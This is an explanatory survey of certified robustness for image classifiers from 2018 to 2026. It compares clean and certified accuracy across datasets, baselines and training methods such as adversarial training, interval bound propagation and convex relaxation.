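# The clean-accuracy cost of certifiably robust image classifiers, 2018–2026

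## What is measured and how

An image classifier is a program, almost always a neural network, that sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. Someone who knows the network can usually make an ordinary classifier give a wrong answer by changing a picture too slightly for a person to notice. A certifiably robust classifier comes with a mathematical proof, worked out image by image, that no change below a stated size can make it give a wrong answer. Such a classifier usually makes more mistakes than an ordinary one on unaltered pictures, and since about 2018 researchers have tried to reduce that loss of accuracy while keeping the proofs.

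CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, gives a typical case. *CTBENCH* (Mao, Balauca and Vechev, 2025) reports that a seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, classified 91.27% of the test images correctly after ordinary training. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) reports 81.59% for the same kind of network trained for certification, about ten percentage points lower. For 64.43% of the test images, a verifier could prove that the certified network's answer was right and would stay right under any alteration that changed no pixel value by more than 2/255 of the brightness range.

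### Perturbations and norms

To a network, an image x is a list of numbers, one for each pixel and colour channel, which researchers usually scale to run from 0 (dark) to 1 (full brightness). A perturbation δ is a second list of the same length, added to the first. It is adversarial if the network classifies x correctly and x + δ wrongly. Some limit on δ is necessary, because a large enough change destroys any picture: Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point out that an attacker who may move every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniformly grey. The limit is the radius, ε, and its meaning depends on how one measures the size of δ. Two measures dominate:

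- ℓ∞ norm: ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, the largest change to any single value
- ℓ2 norm: ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the Euclidean length of the whole change

An ℓ∞ limit lets the attacker change every value in an image by up to ε, while an ℓ2 limit caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, and image files store each value in steps of 1/255. At ℓ∞ radius 2/255, the attacker can change all 3,072 values by two steps each, a perturbation with an ℓ2 length of about 111/255. At ℓ2 radius 36/255, the attacker can change one value by 36 steps or spread the change evenly, moving each value by about two thirds of a step. Accuracies under the two norms therefore measure resistance to different attackers, so subtracting one from the other does not give a meaningful result.

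### Four accuracies

Clean accuracy, also called standard or natural accuracy, is the share of unaltered test images that a network classifies correctly. True robust accuracy at radius ε is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly under every perturbation within ε. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) observes that clean accuracy is the special case of radius zero.

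For most networks of useful size nobody can compute true robust accuracy. There are far too many perturbations to try, and exact methods of proof need time that, in the worst case, grows exponentially with the size of the network. Researchers approach it from two sides instead. Empirical robust accuracy is the share of test images that the network still classifies correctly after the strongest attack anyone tried. Certified accuracy is the share that the network classifies correctly and for which there is a proof that no perturbation within the radius changes the answer. For one model, at one radius, on one set of images:

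certified ≤ true robust ≤ empirical robust ≤ clean

Certified accuracy cannot exceed true robust accuracy, which cannot exceed accuracy under attack, which cannot exceed clean accuracy. If a proof covers an image, no allowed perturbation can make the network misclassify it, so the image is truly robust. Every attack within the radius therefore fails on it, including the strongest one tried. An image that survives that attack must also be classified correctly when unaltered, because the attacker can choose to leave it unchanged.

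De Palma's network has 64.43% certified accuracy, 70.62% accuracy under AutoAttack (a standard set of attacks) and 81.59% clean accuracy. Its true robust accuracy lies between the first two figures, which are about six points apart. This gap can be much wider. A CNN7 in the same work, trained only on images already perturbed by an attack (adversarial training), had 88.23% clean accuracy and 73.26% under AutoAttack, yet the verifier could certify only 1.2% of the first 500 test images. This network may well be more robust than the certified one, but there is no proof of it.

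The upper end of the band depends on the strength of the attack. Mądry and colleagues attacked one of their own MNIST networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges the image in the direction that raises the network's error and pulls it back inside the radius after each step. With 40 steps from a single starting point, accuracy was 93.2%. With 100 steps from each of 20 starting points, the same network's accuracy was 89.3%. Li (2023), in *Certifiably Trustworthy Deep Learning Systems at Scale*, notes that an attack may fail because it is weak, and that stronger attacks have since broken many defences that looked sound.

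The lower end likewise depends on the proof method, since an image without a proof may still be robust. A proof also shows only that the network's answer is stable. Brau and colleagues note that a network can be confidently and provably wrong throughout the neighbourhood of an image. Certified accuracy therefore counts only images that have a proof and are classified correctly.

In published tables, a network's certified accuracy can appear to exceed its accuracy under attack because the two were measured on different sets of images. On TinyImageNet, De Palma reports 32.30% under AutoAttack and 32.6% certified for the same network. The attack figure comes from the whole test set and the certified figure from its first 500 images, because verifying the adversarially trained network used for comparison took so much computation. Over the whole test set, certified accuracy averaged 27.61% across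 training runs.

### Three kinds of proof

Most ℓ∞ results are computed from bounds. A verifier calculates a lower bound on how much the correct class's score exceeds each rival's under any allowed perturbation. If every bound is above zero, the image is certified. When the bounds are too loose to decide, branch-and-bound verification splits the problem into easier ones, typically by fixing whether a particular neuron is on or off, and continues until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time (De Palma allowed 600 seconds per image).

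The main weakness of the bounds is that they can be loose. *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope* (Wong and Kolter, 2017) encloses the outputs that perturbations can produce in a larger region with a simpler shape. If no point in that region changes the class, the image is certified as robust. But the region can include points that no perturbed image produces, and if one of these changes the class, the method fails to certify the image even if it is robust.

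Certifying an image with a Lipschitz-bounded network takes one pass through the network and no search. The network is built so that its output changes by at most a known multiple of the change in the input, so the winning class's lead over the runner-up converts directly into a radius within which the predicted class cannot change.

Randomized smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy and takes a majority vote. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the radius that can be certified. Because the votes are only a sample, the proof holds with high probability rather than certainty, and it covers the slow voting procedure, not the underlying network. Singla, Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100*, do not compare their Lipschitz-based results with smoothing for this reason. Both Lipschitz bounds and smoothing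 work best against ℓ2 perturbations.

### Datasets and standard radii

Most of the published results come from four datasets. MNIST consists of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 of photographs of animals and vehicles. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs, and TinyImageNet is a smaller version of it with fewer classes. Most ℓ∞ work on ImageNet itself uses images shrunk to 64×64 pixels.

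| Dataset | Image size | Classes | Test images | ℓ∞ radii | ℓ2 radii |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28×28, grey | 10 | 10,000 | 0.1, 0.3 | 1.58 |
| CIFAR-10 | 32×32, colour | 10 | 10,000 | 2/255, 8/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| TinyImageNet | 64×64, colour | 200 | 10,000 | 1/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |
| ImageNet | 64×64 under ℓ∞, larger under ℓ2 | 1,000 | 50,000 | 1/255 | 36/255, 72/255, 108/255 |

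For the last two datasets, the test images come from the official validation sets because the test labels are not public. On a set of 10,000 images, one percentage point of accuracy is 100 images.

The radii are conventions, some with rather accidental origins. The two larger ℓ∞ values come from research on attacks, where Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at 0.3 on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Early certified training could not handle radii that large. Wong and Kolter used 0.1 on MNIST and proved an error below 5.8% under any attack within that radius. A year later, *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* (Wong, Metzen and colleagues, 2018) reported certified results at all four of the MNIST and CIFAR-10 radii. Its best single network certified about 54% of CIFAR-10 test images at 2/255 and about 22% at 8/255, which the paper described as the usual radius in empirical work. Both radii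 stayed in use, 2/255 as the easier test and 8/255 as the harder one. For TinyImageNet, the earliest result at 1/255 in the comparison by Mao and colleagues is from Xu and colleagues in 2020.

The ℓ2 radii started as a conversion. Wong and colleagues wanted an ℓ2 ball of roughly the same volume as the ℓ∞ ball they were already using, and took

ε₂ = √(d/π) · ε∞

where d is the number of input values. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and ε∞ = 0.1, this gives 1.58. They add that the two closest digits in the dataset lie at least 3.24 apart, so the radius is about half that distance. Much beyond it, the balls around two different digits could overlap, and no classifier can be right everywhere in both if the digits belong to different classes. For CIFAR-10 and ε∞ = 2/255 they give 36/255. That value follows from the formula only if d counts the 1,024 pixel positions. Counting all 3,072 colour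 values would give about 63/255.

Later work kept using the radius 36/255. Singla and Feizi, in *Skew Orthogonal Convolutions* (2021), took it from a 2019 paper by Li and colleagues. Singla and colleagues also reported results at 72/255 and 108/255 because the certified accuracy of existing Lipschitz-bounded networks fell quickly as the radius grew. On CIFAR-10, it dropped by about 30 percentage points between 36/255 and 108/255.

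### The clean-accuracy gap

The cost of certification is the difference between two clean accuracies:

clean-accuracy gap = clean accuracy of the baseline − clean accuracy of the certified model

When a new method improves on an old one,

share of the gap closed = (old gap − new gap) / old gap

The size of the clean-accuracy gap, and the share of it that a new method closes, depend on the baseline. De Palma's training method adds one component to an earlier method and raises clean accuracy from 79.83% to 81.59% in the same experiments. Measured against the undefended CNN7 at 91.27%, the gap fell from 11.44 points to 9.68, a reduction of about 15%. Measured against a wider undefended network from Mądry and colleagues, which reached 95.2%, the same improvement closes only about 11% of the gap. A baseline with the certified model's own architecture isolates the accuracy lost to certified training.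 The best network available, of any size and with any training data, shows how much accuracy a user gives up in practice. Either baseline is legitimate, as long as the old and new gaps are both measured against it.

A smaller gap in clean accuracy is clear progress only if certified accuracy at the same radius has not fallen. Suppose the baseline has 90% clean accuracy, and a certified model has 80% clean and 60% certified accuracy. Retraining the model with less weight on provability raises clean accuracy to 84% but lowers certified accuracy to 50%. This closes 40% of the gap, but the method is no better than before. Reaching 84% clean accuracy with certified accuracy still at 60% would be a real gain. Removing the weight on provability entirely gives the undefended network, which has no gap and almost no certified accuracy. At the opposite extreme, a program that answers "cat" to every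 CIFAR-10 picture has 10% clean accuracy and 10% certified accuracy at any radius, because nothing can change its answer.

Researchers routinely trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. In many ℓ∞ training methods, they do this by choosing a coefficient that sets how much the training relies on attacks and how much on proved bounds. In randomized smoothing, they adjust the amount of noise. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) reports that, for an earlier smoothing method on CIFAR-10, increasing the standard deviation of the noise from 0.12 to 1.00 cut clean accuracy from 81% to 47% and raised certified accuracy at ℓ2 radius 1.0 from zero to 22%.

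Wong and colleagues also traded clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but they did it with cascades. They trained a series of networks, each on the images that the earlier ones could not certify, and used the answer from the first network that could certify its own. On CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ radius 2/255, this raised their reported certified accuracy from 53.89% to 63.59%, while clean accuracy fell from 68.28% to 64.07%. The 63.59% figure is a weaker guarantee than it looks, because the proof covers only the network that answered. On a perturbed image, an earlier network might certify a different answer, which the cascade would then use. The 2018 cascade is within a point of De Palma's 2026 network in certified accuracy, but their clean accuracies are more than 17 points apart.

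Recent methods can be just as hard to rank, because the clean-accuracy gap and certified accuracy can favour different methods. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) compares a new method, AD-CERT, with De Palma's on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy in every setting, but De Palma's method had slightly higher clean accuracy in most of them.

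## Undefended and adversarially trained baselines

The same-network baseline and the best-available baseline can each be undefended or adversarially trained. An adversarially trained network with the certified model's architecture already resists attacks, so the difference in clean accuracy between the two is roughly the additional accuracy lost by making robustness provable.

### CNN7 with ordinary training

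For most ℓ∞ results, the same-network baseline is CNN7. Mao and colleagues trained a version with more than 10 million parameters. Every layer except the last is followed by batch normalisation, which rescales its outputs, and then ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. After ordinary training, CNN7 correctly classified 99.50% of MNIST test images, 91.27% of CIFAR-10 images and 47.96% of TinyImageNet images. For TinyImageNet, Mao and colleagues doubled the stride of the last convolution to save computation, which lowers the resolution of that layer's output.

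An undefended network's clean accuracy does not depend on a radius or a norm, so one figure per dataset is enough. Adversarial training needs a separate baseline for each radius, because the radius determines which images the network trains on.

### Adversarial training with PGD

Mądry and colleagues made the projected gradient descent (PGD) attack part of training. The aim is to find the network weights θ that minimise the average worst-case loss:

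min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

L is the loss, which grows as the network f_θ gives less probability to the correct class y, and E is the average over the training data. PGD approximates the inner maximum by starting from a random perturbation of each training image within the radius and taking a set number of fixed-size steps, using the gradient of the loss to decide whether to raise or lower each pixel value. Ordinary training then handles the outer minimum by adjusting the weights to reduce the loss on the perturbed image.

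Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used ten steps of 2/255 for a radius of 8/255, and estimated that such an iteration takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one. Mao and colleagues used between one and ten steps, depending on the dataset and radius. They also trained CNN7 with EDAC, a newer method that adds an extra-gradient step to help robustness carry over to test images.

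| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Undefended, clean | PGD, clean | PGD, under attack | EDAC, clean | EDAC, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 98.97% | 99.58% | 98.95% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 99.50% | 99.43% | 93.83% | 99.51% | 95.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 72.41% | 89.18% | 72.42% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 35.93% | 78.95% | 42.48% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 33.16% | 46.79% | 33.16% |

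On MNIST, adversarial training barely reduces clean accuracy, and the two EDAC networks even classify a few more images correctly than the undefended one. On TinyImageNet, clean accuracy falls by just over one point. On CIFAR-10, it falls by two to three points at 2/255 but by more than twelve at 8/255. The CIFAR-10 figures at 2/255 seem reliable, since De Palma's separately trained network came within a point of the PGD network on both measures.

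At 8/255, the PGD network is a weaker baseline. EDAC raised accuracy under attack by more than six points without lowering clean accuracy. A larger network also helps. The WideResNet-34-10 that Mądry and colleagues trained with PGD at this radius has 87.14% clean accuracy and 44.04% accuracy under attack, both about eight points higher than CNN7's.

None of these networks has useful certified accuracy. Mao and colleagues gave their verifier 1,000 seconds per image, and it certified none of the first ten test images for any adversarially trained network. With only ten images, a network with 10% certified accuracy would produce the same result about a third of the time. De Palma's certified accuracy of 1.2% on 500 images is better evidence that the true figure is close to zero, at least on CIFAR-10 at 2/255.

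Part of the reason, as Brau and colleagues explain, is that an attack finds only a lower bound on the worst-case loss, so training against it guarantees nothing about the perturbations the attack missed. The resulting networks are also hard to verify. A neuron is unstable if some allowed perturbations switch it on and others switch it off. A branch-and-bound verifier may have to examine both cases for each unstable neuron, and with many such neurons the number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable. Mao and colleagues estimated the share of unstable neurons by feeding networks randomly perturbed images. On MNIST at radius 0.1, the share in a network trained on interval bounds was about a third of that in the EDAC network.

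### AutoAttack and RobustBench

The accuracies under attack in the table come from AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and needs no tuning for each network. Some, including modified versions of PGD, use the network's gradients, and the rest work without access to its internals. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it.

AutoAttack is also the standard test on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues launched in 2020. The *RobustBench* paper notes that AutoAttack had improved on almost all the published robustness evaluations it rechecked. The leaderboard generally admits only networks that have non-zero gradients, use no randomness and run no optimisation loop while classifying. Defences that break these rules often make gradient-based attacks harder to run without making the network much more robust.

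Even so, AutoAttack sometimes overestimates robustness, so RobustBench also lists the lowest accuracy that any known attack has produced. Other researchers added an operator called MeanSparse to a network from Bartoldson and colleagues, which appeared to raise the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. Attacks adapted to the operator reduced the figure to 73.10%, below that of the original network. Another entry's robust accuracy fell from 71.28% to 64.20% when the evaluators reused perturbations made for the network it was built on.

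Only one of the 98 defended networks in the CIFAR-10 table for ℓ∞ radius 8/255 is noted as verifiably robust. It is a five-layer network from 2020 with 44.73% clean accuracy, 32.64% accuracy under AutoAttack and 32.24% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy is only 0.40 percentage points below its accuracy under attack, but 91 networks rank above it in the table.

### The most accurate networks available

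*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the networks on RobustBench with undefended ones. The best undefended accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 99.50%, unchanged since 2020. The list this figure comes from marks which entries used extra training data, but Bunzel warns that these marks may be imprecise, so it is not safe to assume that a network trained only on CIFAR-10's own images can reach 99.50%.

On average, the adversarially trained networks at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 were 12.01 points less accurate than this baseline on clean images. The average gap was 7.59 points when they were compared with undefended networks of the same or a similar architecture, so more than a third of the 12.01-point gap came from comparing different architectures. Bunzel had to use a related architecture for many networks, but the average gap was similar, at 7.92 points, for the 41 networks with an exact match.

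Adversarially trained networks have improved greatly since Mądry and colleagues' WideResNet. The current RobustBench leader at ℓ∞ radius 8/255 is a WideResNet-94-16 from Bartoldson and colleagues. At ℓ2 radius 0.5, it is a WideResNet-70-16 from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023). Wu, Song and colleagues' newer *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025) surpasses both with ViT-L/2, a large vision transformer that processes an image as a set of small patches. This result is not on the leaderboard.

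| Network | Perturbation | Clean | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, Bartoldson and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| WideResNet-70-16, *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* | ℓ2, 0.5 | 95.54% | 84.97% |
| ViT-L/2, Wu and colleagues | ℓ2, 0.5 | 97.00% | 86.06% |

The ℓ2 radius of 0.5 (about 128/255) is larger than any of the three standard radii for certified CIFAR-10 results. The best network robust to attacks of that size is only 2.5 points less accurate on clean images than the best undefended network.

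All four networks were trained on millions of images produced by diffusion models, which generate new pictures resembling those in a dataset. Wu and colleagues tested the effect of such images by training a smaller transformer on different mixtures. Trained only on CIFAR-10's own images, it had 77.16% clean accuracy and 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine in ten training images were generated, the figures rose to 94.40% and 73.77%. The effect may be smaller for convolutional networks, since transformers tend to overfit small datasets.

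Neither RobustBench nor VanillaBench covers TinyImageNet, so the undefended baseline is CNN7's 47.96%. A larger network could probably do much better, as on CIFAR-10. Both benchmarks cover full-resolution ImageNet, where the best undefended accuracy is 91.00%. Certified ℓ∞ networks classify ImageNet images shrunk to 64×64 pixels, which contain less detail, so subtracting their accuracy from 91.00% would combine the accuracy lost to certification with the accuracy lost to shrinking the images.

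### How far adversarial training can go

Bartoldson and colleagues also asked whether more computing power would make CIFAR-10 networks fully robust at 8/255. They trained eight sizes of WideResNet, with 6 million to 316 million parameters, on 5 million to 100 million generated images of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the loss under attack. For generated images as good as real ones, two of the formulas reduce to

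L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and A, B, α, β and E are constants estimated from the experiments. Making the network larger shrinks the first term and adding images shrinks the second, but E remains however large both become. Converted into accuracy, the fitted E implies that robustness levels off near 90%.

Bartoldson and colleagues used the formulas to show that the previous leading network was too large for its training budget. A network less than a third of its size, trained with the same amount of computation, scored about one point higher under AutoAttack. The 73.71% network used a larger budget and 300 million different generated images. The predicted plateau is an extrapolation far beyond the scales the researchers could test. They estimate that getting close to it would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or some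 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors.

They looked for an explanation in the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack defeated their best network. Three members of the team and the language model GPT-4 tried to classify the perturbed versions. Assuming that people would classify the other 7,371 perturbed images correctly, average human accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted plateau. The team judged 727 images invalid because the perturbation had made the object unrecognisable or made it look like another class.

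Three people from the research team are a small sample, and the near-exact match with the plateau may be partly luck. Still, the invalid images suggest that 8/255 is large enough to change what some CIFAR-10 pictures show. This is also a problem for certified networks, because certifying such a picture would require a network to give the original label to every altered version, including those that people see as something else.

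### One certified network, four baselines

Mao and colleagues trained CNN7 with MTL-IBP, a method that combines attacks with interval bounds. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the network had 78.82% clean and 64.41% certified accuracy. At 8/255, a second network had 54.28% clean and 35.41% certified accuracy. Their clean-accuracy gaps depend heavily on the baseline:

| Baseline | Baseline's clean accuracy | Gap at 2/255 | Gap at 8/255 |
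|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CNN7 | 91.27% | 12.45 points | 36.99 points |
| PGD-trained CNN7, same radius | 88.67% at 2/255, 78.71% at 8/255 | 9.85 points | 24.43 points |
| Best undefended network | 99.50% | 20.68 points | 45.22 points |
| Best adversarially trained network (ViT-L/2, trained at 8/255) | 95.76% | 16.94 points | 41.48 points |

Compared with the undefended CNN7, certified training with MTL-IBP lowered clean accuracy by about 12 points at 2/255. PGD training alone lowered it by 2.60 points, so roughly four fifths of the loss was beyond what adversarial training usually causes. At 8/255, that share was about two thirds, and the split is easier to interpret because the PGD and MTL-IBP networks had almost the same accuracy under attack. At 2/255, the PGD network was also more accurate under attack, by 72.41% to 67.69%, so the extra 9.85-point loss from certified training came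 with proofs of robustness but no additional resistance to known attacks.

The 99.50% baseline is the relevant comparison for someone who wants the most accurate classifier. Using it instead of the undefended CNN7 widens the gap by 8.23 points at either radius. Certified training causes none of that increase, but certification is still partly responsible in practice, because verifying a much larger network with branch and bound would take far too long.

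For a user who needs robustness but not a proof of it, the relevant alternative is the adversarially trained transformer. The 16.94-point gap at 2/255 probably understates the clean accuracy this user would lose by choosing a certified network, because the transformer was trained against perturbations four times as large, and training at a smaller radius usually reduces clean accuracy less. The transformer also had more training data, including millions of generated images, while the MTL-IBP networks used only CIFAR-10's training set.

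## Training on interval bounds and the result on MNIST

The attacks used in adversarial training can miss the worst perturbation. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) shows a handwritten eight that a small network still classified correctly after a PGD attack at radius 0.1 with 200 steps and 10 random restarts. An exhaustive search then found a perturbation within the same radius that caused the network to classify the image as a two.

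The first certified training methods, published between 2017 and 2021, approach the worst loss from above. For each training image x with correct class y, they compute an upper bound B on the loss under any allowed perturbation:

max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ≤ B(x, y)

Training then adjusts the weights θ to make B small. A small enough B also certifies the image. With cross-entropy, the usual loss, if B is below ln 2 (about 0.69), the network gives the correct class more than half of the probability under every allowed perturbation. The early methods differ mainly in how they compute B.

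### The convex relaxation

A ReLU network is linear apart from its ReLUs, so only those need approximating. Wong and Kolter start with a lower limit ℓ and an upper limit u on the input ẑ to each ReLU. If both limits are positive or both are negative, the ReLU is a straight line over the whole range and its output z needs no approximation. If ℓ is negative and u is positive, the neuron is unstable, and they replace the bent line with the smallest triangle that contains it:

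z ≥ 0, z ≥ ẑ, z ≤ u(ẑ − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

With every ReLU replaced, finding the correct class's smallest possible lead over a rival becomes a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Solving one for every rival of every training image would take too long, so Wong and Kolter used the dual, a companion problem in which any admissible solution, even a poor one, gives a valid lower bound on the lead. They showed that the dual has the form of a network very similar to the one that computes gradients in ordinary training, so a single backward pass yields a usable bound. Replacing the real leads in the loss with these lower bounds gives B.

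Most of the computation goes into the limits ℓ and u, which the method computes layer by layer, with a separate pass for each input value and each unstable neuron. Training a small MNIST network took about five hours on one graphics processor, between a hundred and a thousand times as long as ordinary training. A year later, Wong and colleagues reduced the computation by estimating the slowest sums from a limited number of random combinations of neurons, so that it grew linearly with network size instead of quadratically. Even then, Gowal and colleagues could not run the method on the largest of their three networks.

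### Interval bound propagation

In 2018, two groups trained networks on much cruder bounds. DiffAI, by Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, propagated boxes and zonotopes, two kinds of simple geometric shapes, through the network. Boxes give each neuron its own interval, while zonotopes also record some relations between neurons. Gowal and colleagues used only boxes, called the method interval bound propagation (IBP), and developed a loss and a training schedule that made it work. DiffAI's published accuracies are not comparable with the others because its images were scaled differently and its radii do not match the standard ones.

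IBP starts with the image, where each input value xᵢ can change by up to ε in either direction. This gives an interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε, with midpoint xᵢ and half-width ε.

The next step is an affine layer, either fully connected or convolutional, which multiplies its inputs by weights W and adds constants b. If μ holds the midpoints of the incoming intervals and r their half-widths, the outgoing ones are

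μ′ = Wμ + b, r′ = |W| r

where |W| is W with every minus sign removed. The signs do not matter for the width, because in the worst case every input moves in whichever direction pushes the output further. Suppose a neuron computes 2x₁ − 3x₂ + 1, with x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6 and x₂ between 0.1 and 0.3. The midpoint of its output is 2 × 0.5 − 3 × 0.2 + 1 = 1.4, and the half-width is 2 × 0.1 + 3 × 0.1 = 0.5, so the output lies between 0.9 and 1.9.

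A ReLU never decreases as its input increases, so it is enough to apply it to the two ends of the interval:

lower′ = max(0, lower), upper′ = max(0, upper)

Applying these two rules layer by layer gives an interval for each class's score. The correct class's lead over a rival is at least the lower end of its own interval minus the upper end of the rival's.

Gowal and colleagues tighten the last step by merging the subtraction with the final layer. The lead of class y over class j is an affine function of the last hidden layer, with weights w_y − w_j, so the affine rule bounds it directly. A neuron that raises both scores equally then cancels out, whereas separate intervals would count it twice. For their smallest network on MNIST at radius 0.4, this change alone reduced the median error bound from 30.09% to 26.21%. The improvement was much smaller for larger networks.

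For training, IBP assembles a set of worst-case scores ẑ, with the correct class at its lower bound and every other class at its upper bound. Cross-entropy rises when a rival's score rises or the correct class's score falls, so the loss on ẑ is at least as high as the loss on any perturbed image. It serves as the bound B, and the full training loss mixes it with the ordinary loss on the unaltered image's scores z:

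κ · L(z, y) + (1 − κ) · L(ẑ, y)

The coefficient κ starts at 1, which gives ordinary training, and falls to ½ or 0 during the run, while the radius rises slowly from zero to its target. Without this gradual increase in radius, no network in the MNIST tests at radius 0.4 got beyond 11.35% accuracy, which is what a program that always answers "one" would score.

Calculating the intervals takes about as much computation as two extra passes through the network. On a small MNIST network, one round through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with seven-step PGD training and two minutes with the faster version of the convex relaxation.

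### Why the intervals are loose

A tiny network shows what intervals miss. It has one input x between −1 and 1, and its output is the difference between two identical neurons:

y = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x)

The two neurons always have the same value, so the output, which is their difference, is always 0. IBP bounds each neuron separately and doesn't track this relationship. It gives each neuron the interval [0, 1], so its bounds on the output are [0 − 1, 1 − 0], or [−1, 1]. To reach the upper bound, one neuron would have to be at 1 while the other was at 0, which no input can produce.

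The convex relaxation is tighter here because it bounds both neurons in terms of x. With ℓ = −1 and u = 1, the triangle keeps each neuron between max(0, x) and (x + 1)/2. These limits are never more than ½ apart, so the bound on y narrows to [−½, ½].

In the first layer of a real network, before any ReLU, each neuron's interval is exact, since an ℓ∞ attacker can move every pixel independently. In later layers, a neuron's inputs depend on many of the same pixels, so they cannot all move independently. Suppose a neuron has 100 such inputs, half with weight 0.1 and half with weight −0.1. If all the inputs rise by the same amount, the neuron's value does not change. But if each input has an interval of half-width r, the affine rule adds up the absolute weights and gives the neuron an interval of half-width 10r. After three such layers, the half-width is 1,000r, less whatever the ReLUs cut off.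 Mao and colleagues note that the error of interval bounds grows exponentially with network depth.

Intervals for an ordinarily trained network are therefore usually too wide to certify anything. Training on these intervals can reduce the loss only by narrowing them, mostly by shrinking weights or by pushing neurons so far below zero that they stay off under every allowed perturbation. Either change can destroy useful features. For example, a feature that compares two overlapping patterns may be stable under these perturbations but still have a wide interval. Training then weakens the feature and reduces any clean accuracy that depended on it.

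Gowal and colleagues saw signs of this in their trained networks, where most of the first-layer filter weights were close to zero. They concluded that IBP strongly limits how much a network can represent, so larger networks are often preferable. But the filters are weak evidence against intervals in particular, because networks trained with the convex relaxation had even sparser filters on MNIST, and PGD training also produced sparse ones on CIFAR-10. Some of the loss therefore probably comes from robustness itself.

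The evidence that networks adapt to the intervals is stronger. Gowal and colleagues checked their IBP-trained networks twice, once with only interval bounds and once with an exact solver. If the solver did not finish an image within ten minutes, they used a looser method.

| Dataset and ℓ∞ radius | Certified by intervals alone | Certified with the solver |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 97.08% | 97.77% |
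| MNIST, 0.3 | 91.79% | 91.95% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 44.12% | 50.02% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 31.56% | 32.04% |

At the larger radius on each dataset, the solver added less than half a percentage point. The intervals for these networks were no longer very loose, so a better verifier could not recover much. Loose bounds had already kept the networks from learning some features during training. At 2/255 the solver added almost six points, which means many images were robust even though their intervals were too wide to prove it.

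### First results on CIFAR-10

Two later methods made IBP training easier. CROWN-IBP (Zhang and colleagues, 2020) computes intervals for the hidden layers, then bounds the final scores more tightly with a linear relaxation related to the convex one. It shifts to plain intervals as the radius grows. Gowal and colleagues had suggested using tighter bounds early in training, when the intervals of a large network can become extremely wide. Xu and colleagues refined the method, also in 2020, by bounding the loss directly instead of each class's lead, which makes it practical for datasets with many classes.

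For CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues made 3,200 passes through the training set on 32 specialised processor cores, and spent half of that run raising the radius. A run of 350 passes with smaller batches lost almost four points of certified accuracy at 8/255. In 2021, Shi and colleagues made three changes that allowed a much shorter schedule. They rescaled the initial weights so that the intervals would grow at a constant rate from layer to layer, added a penalty that controls which neurons are on, off or unstable, and put batch normalisation before every ReLU. They also introduced the version of CNN7 that later work adopted.

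| Method | Clean, 2/255 | Certified, 2/255 | Clean, 8/255 | Certified, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convex relaxation, Wong and colleagues, 2018 | 68.28% | 53.89% | 28.67% | 21.78% |
| IBP, Gowal and colleagues, 2018 | 70.16% | 50.02% | 49.49% | 32.04% |
| CROWN-IBP, 2020 | 71.52% | 53.97% | 46.29% | 33.38% |
| IBP, Shi and colleagues, 2021 | 66.84% | 52.85% | 48.94% | 34.97% |

These are the accuracies first reported for single networks. Mao and colleagues credit the CROWN-IBP figures to Xu and colleagues, but *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) credits them to Zhang and colleagues.

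At 8/255, IBP raised clean accuracy by more than 20 points and certified accuracy by more than 10 in a single year. Over the next three years, certified accuracy rose by only about three more points and clean accuracy did not improve. At 2/255, there was no clear progress. CROWN-IBP was slightly ahead of the convex relaxation on both measures, and the other two methods were below it in certified accuracy.

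IBP networks were much less accurate on clean CIFAR-10 images than Gowal and colleagues' undefended networks, which classified 83.34% correctly. The gap was about 13 percentage points at a perturbation radius of 2/255 and 34 at 8/255.

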